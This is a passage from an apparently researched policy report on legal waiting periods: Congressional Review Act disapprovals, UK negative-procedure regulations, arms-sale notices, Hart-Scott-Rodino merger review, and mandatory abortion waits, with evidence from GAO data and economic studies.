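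Few agencies have relied on the theory so far. More often, they have used interim final rules to delay compliance deadlines, as with the steel mills, or claimed that a presidential order left them no choice. The Energy Department repealed a limit on the water flow of showerheads within a week of such an order and gave no other explanation. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the standard. A similar repeal, which opened a protected part of the Atlantic to commercial fishing, is now in court.

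In July 2025 the EPA delayed emission standards for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, without first asking for public comments. It said the plants couldn't meet the standards in time. Later that year it withdrew the delay because it no longer believed the plants faced serious immediate difficulties. In November the president exempted all the plants for two years anyway, calling the timetable impossible. Hart-Curran and Kranz think an ordinary comment period might have settled whether the plants could comply before the government took three different positions on the question. But a comment period wouldn't have bound the president, who used a separate power under the Clean Air Act that requires no comments.

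Courts have ruled against the government in some cases. A federal court in Washington blocked most of a rule that would have sharply limited immigration appeals, rejecting the claim that the rule was only internal procedure. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas, partly because the government hadn't taken comments, although another court had earlier upheld the fee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

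It isn't clear that agencies skip the comment period more often than they used to. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found no comment period for about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. In GAO's older data, for 2003 to 2010, the figure was 44% for non-major rules and 35% for major ones. The counts may use different definitions, but they don't suggest a large increase. The kind of rule that agencies issue this way has changed, however. In June 2026 they issued 60 rules using some type of shortcut, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Most were temporary rules that imposed few or no obligations. Only seven were interim final rules, but those seven, including the Medicaid work requirements, contained 162 of the 198 obligations.

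## What do legislatures do with the time to block a rule?

The US Congress seldom uses the time to block a rule. By April 2026, Congress and the president had overturned 42 regulations under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, 41 of them in the first year of a new president from a different party. This suggests that the result depends much more on who is in office during the review period than on how long members have to study a regulation. The British Parliament has blocked even fewer rules, and Congress has blocked even fewer arms sales under the US procedure for reviewing them.

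### How Congress disapproves a rule

Under the Act, an agency has to send each final rule to both chambers of Congress and to the GAO before the rule can take effect. Any member can then introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The Act fixes the wording of the resolution, so Congress can reject a rule but can't amend it.

The Act helps opponents of a rule most in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A disapproval resolution needs only a simple majority. If a committee holds the resolution for 20 days without acting, 30 senators can petition to remove it from the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional* (2026). Debate lasts at most ten hours. The resolution then goes to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can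 save a rule with the support of 34 senators.

Congress once had an easier way to block executive decisions. When it delegated power to the executive branch, it often kept a "legislative veto", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026). Many of these provisions let one chamber, or both together, cancel a decision without the president's agreement.

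The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to stay. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House of Representatives did so in 1975. The Court held that the House was making law because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and then present it to the president. A one-chamber veto meets neither requirement, and a two-chamber veto still bypasses the president. The same reasoning covers regulations, because voiding a binding rule changes the duties of everyone under it. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had put such vetoes in nearly 200 laws and that they were an important check on the powers it had delegated.

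*Chadha* made it much harder for Congress to stop an executive decision. Under a two-chamber veto, the president needed a majority in one chamber to protect a decision, but now needs only a third of one chamber.

### Sixty days, counted three ways

The Act contains several time limits, and three of them are 60 days long.

| Period | How the 60 days run | What ends with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for major rules | Calendar days | The rule takes effect |
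| Time to introduce a disapproval | Calendar days, leaving out long recesses | Members can no longer start the special procedure |
| Time for the Senate to act | Days on which the Senate meets | A disapproval needs 60 votes again |

Only the first of these delays the rule. The Senate's 60 days usually take several months, so a major rule can be in force long before the fast procedure expires. Congress can also void a rule already in force, so it doesn't need the wait to disapprove one.

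The wait can spare people the expense of complying with a rule that Congress is about to strike down. Some of the Act's sponsors gave this as the wait's purpose, according to GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026), an audit of how agencies apply it. But the wait prevents this expense only if Congress and the president act within the 60 days, and the first successful disapproval took twice that long.

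In November 2000, a week after the presidential election, the Clinton administration published a rule on repetitive strain injuries at work. The sixty-day wait ended on 13 January 2001, while Clinton was still president. George W. Bush signed Congress's disapproval of the rule on 20 March. Employers still avoided most of the expense because their first duties under the rule didn't begin until October 2001, so the late compliance deadline protected them better than the wait did.

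The timing was similar in the most recent change of government. A major rule that Congress received in August 2024 could take effect in October, three months before a president willing to sign its repeal took office. Only major rules that Congress received after about 21 November were still waiting to take effect when Donald Trump became president.

### Why a quarter of major rules came too early

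Agencies often don't provide the full 60 days. GAO checked all 462 major rules from the Biden administration and found that agencies set effective dates too early for 119 (26%) without claiming an exception. They claimed an exception for another 82, mostly for good cause. The remaining 261 (56%) had the full wait.

Nineteen of the 119 rules narrowly missed the requirement, giving between 56 and 59 days. Another 57 gave between 30 and 55 days. The other 43 gave less than 30, and in some of these cases Congress received the rule only after its stated effective date.

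The Department of Health and Human Services issued 53 of the 119 rules. It sometimes counted the 60 days from when the public could first inspect a rule instead of from official publication, which can be weeks later for a long rule. The department says it has little choice, because Medicare payment rules are very long and must by law take effect by certain dates.

The other main cause is that the wait also depends on when Congress "receives" the rule, a term the Act doesn't define. Both chambers insist on paper copies, although GAO accepts rules by email. The House wants a copy signed in ink and delivered to the parliamentarian's staff in the Speaker's Rooms, and counts the rule as received when they stamp it. In the Senate, the copy should go to the vice president's office, and taking it to the parliamentarian instead delays it. Agriculture Department officials thought a rule had arrived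 when it reached a mailroom in the Capitol, but it can take weeks to get from the drop-off point to the right office. Treasury officials described couriers who arrived when the buildings were closed.

An agency has to choose the effective date before it knows when Congress will record the rule as received. Health officials told the auditors that this made compliance "virtually impossible". That seems exaggerated, since the Environmental Protection Agency got the date wrong for only one of its 35 major rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission for one of 29.

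Allowing more time between publication and the effective date would prevent many of the violations. The Energy Department and the Treasury together issued 24 major rules with effective dates 60 to 62 days after publication. Fifteen of these broke the requirement, and 12 of the 15 would have met it with another 15 days. GAO recommends that both departments allow 75 days where they can, and that Congress define receipt, for example as delivery to a named office. Officials at all four agencies GAO interviewed would prefer to send rules electronically, but the Senate parliamentarian is worried about information security and maintenance costs.

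The early dates probably didn't save any rule from repeal, because Joe Biden was president throughout the period and would not have signed disapprovals of his own administration's rules. The Act's 60-day wait generally overrides an earlier date in a rule, so a company that trusted the printed date may have started paying for compliance before the law required it. For Medicare, an early date could also mean that the government changed its payments to hospitals and doctors too soon.

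### Why disapprovals follow elections

Congress very rarely blocks a rule. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts more than 500 disapproval resolutions introduced between 1996 and March 2025, while agencies issued over 109,000 rules. The 42 successful resolutions were concentrated in four short periods.

| Years | Rules overturned | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush |
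| 2017–2018 | 16 | Donald Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Joe Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Donald Trump |

Presidents can veto a disapproval and rarely want to repeal their own administration's rules, so a disapproval normally has to wait for a president who opposes the rule and has a friendly majority in both chambers. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator who used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a federal land plan in North Dakota, says much the same in his essay defending it, *The Congressional Review Act* (2026). He counts 60 resolutions that passed both chambers by April 2026, of which presidents vetoed 17. Biden vetoed 11 of those 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

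A new president can help block rules from the previous president's term because the Act gives rules submitted late in a session a second review period. If Congress receives a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in its session, a full new review period begins on the 15th working day of the next session. According to the Congressional Research Service, this is meant to stop an administration from avoiding review by submitting rules just before Congress adjourns. The provision applies every year, but it matters most after an election, when a different Congress and president may conduct the second review.

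Agencies can anticipate the carry-over period and publish rules before it begins. For rules from the end of Biden's term, it began on 16 August 2024. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, by Jones and Revesz in The Regulatory Review, describes how the White House office that reviews important rules got the administration's priorities finished before then, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. This account fits GAO's count of 185 major rules in Biden's last year, compared with an average of 92 a year over the previous three, although administrations also hurry at the end of a term for other reasons.

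Thirteen of the 22 rules that Congress disapproved in 2025 came from the carry-over period. Five of those were late because courts had set deadlines after advocacy groups sued to force the agencies to act. Congress overturned these five within months, which also barred the agencies from issuing similar rules. Only two of the 13 were rules that the White House office had reviewed and chosen to release during the risky period. They were the only ones Congress overturned among the more than 100 major rules issued in those months without a court-ordered deadline.

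Jones and Revesz see this as a success for the office's planning. Revesz ran the office at the time, so he is judging his own work. The low number could also reflect the limits on the Senate's time, since each resolution can take up to ten hours of debate and the fast procedure lasts only a few months. Either way, an administration that plans ahead can protect its most important rules from Congress without changing their content. The rules Congress can still block are often minor, such as one on motor vehicles in a single national park.

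Majorities in both chambers sometimes object to a rule while the president whose administration made it is still in office, as the 17 vetoed resolutions show. In those cases, Congress was willing to block the rule but could not do so alone, and more days would not have helped.

The Act may also discourage agencies from writing rules that Congress would hate. Cramer calls it a "looming threat". But an agency has little to fear from it during the first three years of a president's term, when that president can veto any disapproval.

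The next two years will be a good test of whether the veto decides which rules are repealed. Dorf (2026) points out in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* that from January 2027 the Democrats will control both chambers without a veto-proof majority in either. Rules from the last months of 2026 will carry over to them, and the Senate will be able to pass disapprovals by a simple majority. If the veto is decisive, there should be many disapproval votes and hardly any repeals. There may be exceptions, since Trump let a housing bill become law without his signature in 2026 and could do the same with a disapproval he doesn't care about.

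### The dispute over the 2025 disapprovals

The other nine disapprovals in 2025 were of actions that the Biden administration had never sent to Congress, because it didn't consider them rules. Three of these actions were waivers that allowed California to set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government, and six were plans for managing public land, the oldest from 2022.

The Trump administration itself submitted the California waivers to Congress, which voted them down even though both GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, had concluded that they weren't rules. Republican members asked GAO for an opinion on the land plans. GAO decided that the plans were rules, and the Senate's time to block them started on the date of that decision.

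Jones and Revesz argue that this broke the law with the waivers and removed any time limit with the plans. The Act covers rules, not decisions on individual requests, and a waiver answers a request from one state. If the clock can start years later, Congress could block anything an agency has failed to submit since 1996. The validity of oil and gas leases that companies hold under old land plans may now be in doubt. Jones and Revesz also object that Congress is making changes that are hard to reverse through a quick procedure that allows no amendments.

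Defenders of the waiver votes answer that Congress decides for itself what counts as a rule. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the Act lets Congress review any action that an agency submits for that purpose, so GAO's opinion is irrelevant. Buschbacher and Conde add in the same journal that GAO described its own memo as mere "observations". They also argue that the waiver has national reach because other states can adopt California's standards once it is granted. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Can’t Legally End California’s Tough Air Pollution Law* replies that those states make their own decisions, and that a decision about one party often affects others without becoming a rule.

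The defence is stronger for the land plans. Larkin (2024) argues in *The Return of the Congressional Review Act* that a rule can't be considered in effect if the agency never submitted it. Otherwise an agency could avoid review by not submitting its rules. Cramer notes that GAO found an Alaskan land plan to be a rule in 2017, five years before the oldest of the six plans, which undercuts the claim that officials had no reason to expect their plans to be treated as rules.

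The argument that the waivers are rules because they were submitted to Congress is too broad. It would let a new administration send Congress almost any decision of its predecessor, call it a rule, and have it repealed with 51 votes. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment committee, expects such cases to be "very, very rare" (Brugger, 2026, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*), but only the restraint of whichever party holds power keeps them rare.

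Agencies can protect their actions by submitting more of them to Congress. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) observes that if an agency doesn't submit an action, the period for disapproving it never starts and so cannot expire. It advises agencies to notify Congress of guidance documents and land orders as well as ordinary rules. Once the period starts, it can run out before Congress votes. Senator Mike Lee tried to overturn the management plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument in Utah, but the Senate's 60th day passed on 11 June 2026 without a vote, according to the Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group that opposed him.

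A disapproval's effect on future rules is unsettled, because the Congressional Review Act bans rules that are "substantially the same" as the overturned one but doesn't define the phrase. Agencies have issued a new version of an overturned rule only twice, and Congress didn't try to overturn either new version. Guillén (2026) reported in August, in *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*, that a full appeals court had agreed to reconsider the question after a panel of its judges ruled on it.

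### British regulations and American arms sales

Two other procedures give a legislature a fixed time to block the executive.

| Decision | Wait before it takes effect | Who can block it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major US regulation | 60 days | Both chambers with the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | 42 rules of all sizes overturned, 1996 to April 2026 |
| UK regulation under the negative procedure | 21 days, by convention | Either House of Parliament | One annulled by the Commons in 1979, and none in the next four decades |
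| Large US arms sale | 30 days, or 15 for close allies | Both chambers with the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | No notified sale blocked by a resolution as of 2025 |

Most British regulations that Parliament can block go through the "negative procedure". A minister signs the regulation and lays it before Parliament, and it stands unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days. As in the United States, the period for objecting is longer than the wait before a regulation takes effect, so a regulation may already be in force when Parliament annuls it.

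Either House can act alone, a power Congress lost in *Chadha*, but the Houses almost never use it. The House of Commons annulled an order on paraffin prices in 1979, and the House of Lords annulled election rules for London's new mayor and assembly in 2000. The government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so a motion to annul seldom reaches a vote. Restoring Congress's one-chamber veto would therefore do little when the president's party controls both chambers.

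A count of annulments leaves out some useful review that takes place in Britain during those weeks. Parliamentary committees read the regulations and report drafting errors and doubtful uses of power, and departments often issue corrections in response.

American arms sales show the difference a presidential veto makes. The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of a large sale and wait before making the formal offer. Until the law changed after *Chadha*, the two chambers could together block a sale without the president's approval. In 1981 the House voted against selling radar planes to Saudi Arabia, and Ronald Reagan saved the sale only by winning in the Senate, 52 to 48. In 1986 both chambers voted against selling missiles to the same country. The law had changed by then, so Reagan could veto the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.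 Congress still changed the sale, because Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to keep the support of enough senators.

In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to avoid the waiting period for 22 arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

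Members have more influence before the official 30 days begin, when the executive still wants their agreement and the terms of a sale are still open. The State Department customarily shows a planned sale to senior members of the foreign affairs committees and tries to settle their objections before sending the formal notice. Senators used this stage to delay a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey for years, and the department sent the notice in January 2024 only after Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO. But no law requires the department to wait for members' consent. In February 2025 it notified Congress of bomb and missile sales to Israel over the objection of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee.

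## Why must large mergers wait before they close?

Large mergers have to wait because they are hard to undo. Before 1976, US antitrust agencies often won a case against a merger years after it had closed, when they could no longer restore the acquired company. The wait lets the agencies go to court before a merger closes. They act against fewer than 1% of reported deals, but there is good evidence that the prospect of a review also keeps some competitors from trying to merge.

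### Winning too late

In the 1950s El Paso Natural Gas was California's only natural gas supplier. Pacific Northwest Pipeline wanted to sell its surplus there, so El Paso bought the company. The Department of Justice (DOJ) sued in 1957. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1964 and ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay", but El Paso took another ten years to do so. William Baer (1996), who told this story in a speech as head of the FTC's competition bureau, cites an estimate that El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept the company.

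The agencies could already ask a court to stop a merger before it closed, but they often heard about it too late. Companies closed suspect deals quickly and quietly, in what lawyers called "midnight mergers". Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, which keeps the companies apart until trial, in only 50. Baer infers that the government learned of nearly 70% too late. The true share could be lower, since the government may have had other reasons for not asking.

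Closing early benefited even a company that expected to lose in court. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly this period, but the economist Kenneth Elzinga found that the remedy was unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he examined. Only four turned out well, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. The fourth was a purchase of shares, which a buyer can sell if it hasn't yet combined the businesses.

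A merger is hard to reverse once the businesses have been combined. The buyer replaces or sells the acquired company's technology and trademarks, and moves or dismisses its staff. Congressman Peter Rodino, one of the sponsors of the 1976 law, compared breaking up a merged company to unscrambling an omelet, according to the FTC's history of the law. Judges were often unwilling to order a breakup. Even a successful breakup doesn't refund customers who paid too much in the meantime.

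A merger may be impossible to undo once it closes, so there is value in waiting for the agency's findings while the companies can still either merge or stay apart. Economists call this quasi-option value. The argument is weaker if the buyer keeps the new business separate, because a court can then order its sale. But customers may still suffer until the sale, because an owner of both companies has little reason to make them compete.

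Advance notice alone didn't solve the problem. From 1969 the FTC required large companies to report mergers ahead of time, but it had no authority to make them wait. According to Baer, the companies had no reason to supply information quickly or to delay the merger while the agency prepared its case.

### From filing to closing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 introduced the waiting period. Both companies must file if their deal exceeds a size threshold, which was $126.4 million for most of 2025. They describe their businesses and hand over internal documents that discuss how the deal would affect competition. George Cary, then a senior FTC official, said in 1996 that these documents are often the most important part of the filing.

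The staff have 30 days to read the filing and interview the companies, outside experts and anyone who has complained. In a cash tender offer, where a buyer offers to buy shares directly from shareholders for cash, the staff have only 15 days. Cary took the shorter period as a sign that Congress didn't want the law to influence which rival bidder wins.

If the staff see no problem, the agencies can end the wait early. They suspended early terminations in February 2021 and restored them in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back*. In the year to September 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests, compared with 861 of 1,133 in 2020.

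If the staff still have serious questions, the agency sends a second request, which holds up the deal until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. In a cash tender offer, the wait ends 10 days after the buyer has substantially complied. To extend the wait again, the agency must get the companies to agree or ask a federal court. Otherwise, the companies can close once the time runs out.

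The DOJ now offers a faster option, described in *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), the law firm Dechert's review of merger investigations. The companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the matter. About five weeks later, the DOJ decides whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation.

### What the wait adds to a lawsuit

The 1976 law gave the agencies notice, evidence and time to prepare a case. It didn't make any more mergers illegal, and an agency that wants to block one still has to convince a judge. The law also gave buyers a reason to hurry, because they can't close until they answer the second request. Previously, a buyer that already owned the business profited from a slow investigation.

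Baer contrasts El Paso with a similar case from 1995. Questar, the only company transporting natural gas to Salt Lake City, wanted to buy half of Kern River, its only possible competitor. During the wait, FTC staff found that Questar had already cut prices for some large customers to keep them from switching. The FTC authorized a lawsuit and the companies abandoned the deal, all within months. The comparison makes the new law look slightly more effective than it is, because Questar chose not to fight. But if it had fought, an injunction could have kept the two businesses apart during the case.

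Two recent cases show how much depends on the judge. In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, the only other company running clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. The judge granted a preliminary injunction and the companies dropped the deal. Earlier that year the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR, which owned a maker of medical device coatings, from buying that maker's largest rival. The FTC lost, although GTCR sold part of its coatings business in response to the lawsuit.

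States can sue to block a merger even if the federal agencies decide not to challenge it. Dechert reports that in 2026 the DOJ closed an eight-month investigation of Paramount Skydance's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery, concluding that the deal would help consumers. A group of state attorneys general then sued to block it.

### How often the agencies step in

The latest figures, for October 2024 to September 2025, are in the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

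| Stage | Deals |
|---|---|
| Companies reported the deal | 2,006 |
| Agencies could have sent a second request | 1,944 |
| One agency opened an initial investigation | 189 (9.7% of 1,944) |
| Agency sent a second request | 41 (2.1% of 1,944) |
| Agency took enforcement action | 18, including two unreported deals |

The agencies filed only five of the 18 actions as lawsuits without a settlement already in place, and the DOJ later settled the two it had filed (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*). Five more deals went ahead under settlements agreed at the start. Companies abandoned four deals and restructured another four after the agencies raised concerns. So most of the changes happened without a judge's ruling, though companies would have had little reason to give way if the agencies couldn't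 sue.

The number of enforcement actions fell from 32 the year before. These counts depend partly on the agencies' judgment about whether a company dropped a deal because of the investigation.

Investigations of deals that worry the agencies last much longer than the 30-day wait. The law firm Dechert found that significant investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted 9.9 months on average. The median was 11.6 months in 2025, up from 9.1 in 2017, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*. Another law firm, Akin (2026), notes that the agencies publicize relatively few outcomes of second requests, so nobody outside the government can calculate a complete average.

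### What happened when smaller deals became exempt

In 2001 the reporting threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Companies with deals below the new threshold no longer had to tell the agencies and wait, but the rules on which mergers were legal stayed the same. The number of deals reported fell by 70%.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses the change to measure the effect of the reviews. Like the gun studies, it uses difference-in-differences, but with two comparisons instead of one. The first compares newly exempt mergers with mergers large enough to need reporting both before and after 2001. The second compares "horizontal" mergers, in which both companies are in the same industry, with all others. Horizontal mergers are the most likely to reduce competition, so they were the most likely to be challenged in a review.

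Write H for the logarithm of the yearly number of horizontal mergers, N for the same figure for other mergers, and Δ for the change after 2001. The two comparisons together amount to

(ΔH − ΔN) for newly exempt deals − (ΔH − ΔN) for deals that were never exempt.

A recession that reduced all small deals equally would lower both H and N, so its effect would cancel out within the first bracket. A greater interest in buying competitors would raise H in both brackets, so its effect would cancel out between them. The remaining difference should be the effect of the exemption, unless something else in 2001 encouraged only small mergers between competitors.

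Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Among these deals, mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other mergers, but there was no similar rise among larger deals. Wollmann concludes that the reviews had been deterring many mergers between competitors. The agencies' annual figures don't show this effect because they don't include deals that were never proposed.

The 2019 study left out mergers whose value the companies hadn't disclosed, about 60% of all deals. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found the same pattern among them, with horizontal mergers increasing relative to the rest after 2001. Mergers with undisclosed values also became more common, rising nearly 50% relative to other mergers by 2011. Some law firms warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can draw the agencies' attention, so companies probably withheld at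 least some of these values deliberately.

### Did the extra mergers do harm?

Wollmann acknowledges that the 2019 study doesn't show that the extra mergers hurt anyone. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives three reasons not to read the study as showing harm.

One objection is that an industry can contain many separate markets. Two hospitals a thousand miles apart are in the same industry but don't compete. Stapp cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the official industry category was at least 100 times as large as the affected market. Many of the mergers Wollmann classed as horizontal may therefore have joined companies that weren't rivals. But this doesn't explain why same-industry mergers rose only where companies no longer had to report them.

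Stapp also argues that the exemption may have encouraged harmless or useful mergers by making them cheaper and less uncertain. Lower filing costs should have encouraged other mergers just as much, so they can't explain the result alone. But the risk of a long investigation falls mostly on companies merging within the same industry, including those whose merger would do no damage. Some of the extra deals were probably harmless, though their number can't be determined from the study.

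The last objection is that the government blocked too few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after, to tell whether the exemption caused the drop. That is true, but it doesn't count against deterrence, which keeps companies from proposing mergers the government would block.

A newer study of the same reform, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, compares more and less exposed industries over two decades. It also finds a shift toward same-industry deals and toward companies that make repeated acquisitions. More surprisingly, it finds a shift toward larger deals. If companies stopped disclosing the value of their smaller purchases, as Wollmann's later work suggests, deals could look larger on average than they were.

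The best evidence of harm comes from kidney dialysis. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics close to home. A local market may consist of two clinics worth $3–5 million each, far below the current reporting threshold of about $134 million. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete for patients on quality.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examines about 4,000 changes in the ownership of dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report roughly half of them. When a reported deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in close to 90% of cases. It almost never did so when the deal was exempt from reporting, even if one company ended up owning every clinic in the area. After exempt deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from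 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

Wollmann estimates that making all these deals reportable would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion at a cost of $10 million. The benefit estimate relies on a model of how patients, clinics and the FTC would have behaved, and the cost estimate leaves out what companies would have spent on filing. Still, filing would have to cost companies about $2.1 billion to cancel out the estimated gain.

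Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, because the patients are very ill and the markets very small. Evidence from other industries is mixed. When drug companies bought competing products, prices rose much more if the deals avoided review. But after hospital mergers, prices rose about as much whether or not the companies had reported the deal. If review worked well for hospitals, the reported mergers that went ahead should have been less harmful than the unreported ones.

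### Gun-jumping and incomplete filings

The wait protects competition only if the companies stay separate until it ends. Starting to act as one company too soon, for example by letting the buyer run the other's business, is called "gun-jumping." A company that does this or fails to file is liable for up to $53,088 a day.

The oil companies XCL, Verdun and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million in a case the FTC brought in January 2025. Verdun was buying EP for $1.4 billion, and before the deal closed, EP let Verdun and XCL, which had the same management, take control of important parts of its daily operations. The penalty was 0.4% of the purchase price. One company that ignored the whole 30-day wait could be fined at most about $1.6 million, so the fine alone may not deter a company that expects to gain much more by starting early.

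Other companies have tried to avoid the wait altogether. Cary describes how Sara Lee, whose Kiwi brand had 90% of the US mass market for shoe polish, bought the rival brand Griffin in 1991 as part of a larger purchase. Sara Lee offered to buy the business only if the deal went unreported, and it assigned too much of the price to the British half so that the American half would fall below the reporting threshold. It later paid $3.1 million and had to sell Griffin.

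Even a full waiting period can achieve nothing if a company leaves important documents out of its filing, whether or not it means to. Automatic Data Processing filed for a merger without including its internal documents. Nothing else in the filing worried the FTC's staff, so they didn't send a second request, and the merger closed. They investigated only after members of the public complained. According to one of the missing documents, the deal would let the company "monopolize the salvage industry in an expeditious, and timely manner". The company paid $2.97 million, though Cary found no evidence that it had hidden the documents deliberately.

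### The expanded form of 2025

To make the first 30 days more useful, the agencies introduced an expanded form on 10 February 2025 that required companies to say more about who owned them, how the deal worked and where they competed. The agencies estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours to prepare instead of 37, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. At the 2025 rate of about 3,900 filings a year, that would add more than 260,000 hours of work, most of it for deals that raise no concerns. Companies rushed to file before the change, reporting 213 deals in February and 75 in March.

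A&O Shearman notes that the agencies didn't open noticeably more investigations or send more second requests after the form took effect, and doubts that the form was worth the expense. But these totals are a poor test of its value, because the form applied for less than eight months of the reporting year and new officials had just taken over both agencies. Better information could also have helped the staff choose the right deals to investigate without investigating more of them.

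The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued over the form in January 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. The Act lets the FTC demand only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger, and the court held that the form demanded more, according to Thompson Hine's *Antitrust MonTHly February 2026* (2026). The court also found the rule arbitrary because its costs outweighed its benefits.

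The FTC appealed, but the Fifth Circuit refused to keep the expanded form in force during the appeal. Companies went back to the old form, although they may still use the new one. Ciani-Dausch and colleagues reported that the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The agencies say the old form, which is nearly 50 years old, is inadequate for modern mergers. They asked for public comments in March 2026, and the FTC is considering a new rule whatever happens in court.

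A year of filings on the expanded form should help the agencies defend a new rule better than they defended the last one. They could count how often the added information led staff to investigate a deal they would have let through with only the old form, and how often it let staff end a waiting period early.

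## When does a waiting period do harm?

A waiting period does harm when someone's situation gets worse during it, when people use the advance notice to act before a rule applies to them, or when the delayed decision would have prevented harm. Lawmakers can limit all three with exceptions, but an exception broad enough to cover real emergencies also lets other people avoid the wait.

### The situation gets worse during the wait

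Researchers have studied the harm from delay most closely in waits before abortion, because a pregnancy advances every day and later abortions are riskier and more expensive. By 2020, 26 US states made women wait, usually 24 hours, after receiving information the state required. Half of these states required women to receive it in person, so they had to make two trips.

Supporters of waiting periods for abortion say women need time to reflect and absorb the information. Gary Herbert, then governor of Utah, said a wait lets a woman "fully weigh her options and the implications of that decision", according to *Cooling off or Burdened?* (Myers, 2021). Opponents reply that women have usually decided before they contact a clinic. A federal judge who blocked Tennessee's wait in 2020 called the idea that women must first calm down "highly insulting and paternalistic".

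A Tennessee law that took effect in May 2015 required a woman to see a physician for counseling and then wait at least 48 hours before an abortion. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019) used difference-in-differences to compare Tennessee with 26 other states, and separately with a smaller group of 12. They also compared it with a weighted mix of states whose combined record matched Tennessee's before 2015.

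After Tennessee's waiting-period law took effect, abortions there happened later in pregnancy. The share in the second trimester rose by 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points, from 6.7% in 2014. When the researchers applied the same method to each comparison state, none showed as large a rise.

The evidence on the total number of abortions is weaker. The paper's text gives a fall of 14–17%, but the coefficients in its results work out to 12–14%, and several comparison states had changes just as large. A fall in early abortions would raise the second-trimester share even if nobody waited longer, but not by enough to explain the result. If there were 13% fewer abortions, and all the missing ones were early, the share would rise only from 6.7% to 7.7%.

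Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the law could raise a woman's costs by as much as $929, including travel, lost wages and childcare. Even one more day can be expensive if she then needs a different procedure or has to travel to a more distant clinic. Lindo had earlier testified as an expert witness in litigation over the same law.

People who oppose abortion may see fewer abortions as a success, but few people on either side want the same abortion to happen later. The delay is therefore a drawback of the law on almost any view, even if some supporters think it is worth accepting.

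The Tennessee study can't separate the effect of the 48 hours from that of the second trip. Myers separated them by comparing states that changed their laws after 1992. Waits that required two trips increased second-trimester abortions by 19.1%, reduced abortions overall by 8.9% and increased births by 1.5%. Waits that allowed counseling by phone or other remote means had little effect. If women were changing their minds because they had time to think, both kinds of wait should have reduced abortions. The effect on births was larger in poor counties and in those far from a clinic, which suggests that travel and expense kept many of these women from getting abortions, though counseling in person might also be more persuasive. A state that only wanted to give women time to reflect could keep the wait and drop the second trip.

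### How many women changed their minds in Utah?

In 2012, Utah became the first state with a 72-hour wait for abortion. In *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016) surveyed 500 women at their first visit and reached 309 of them by phone three weeks later. Of these, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. Most of the others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant, or were still trying to get an abortion. One woman had missed her clinic's time limit because of the wait.

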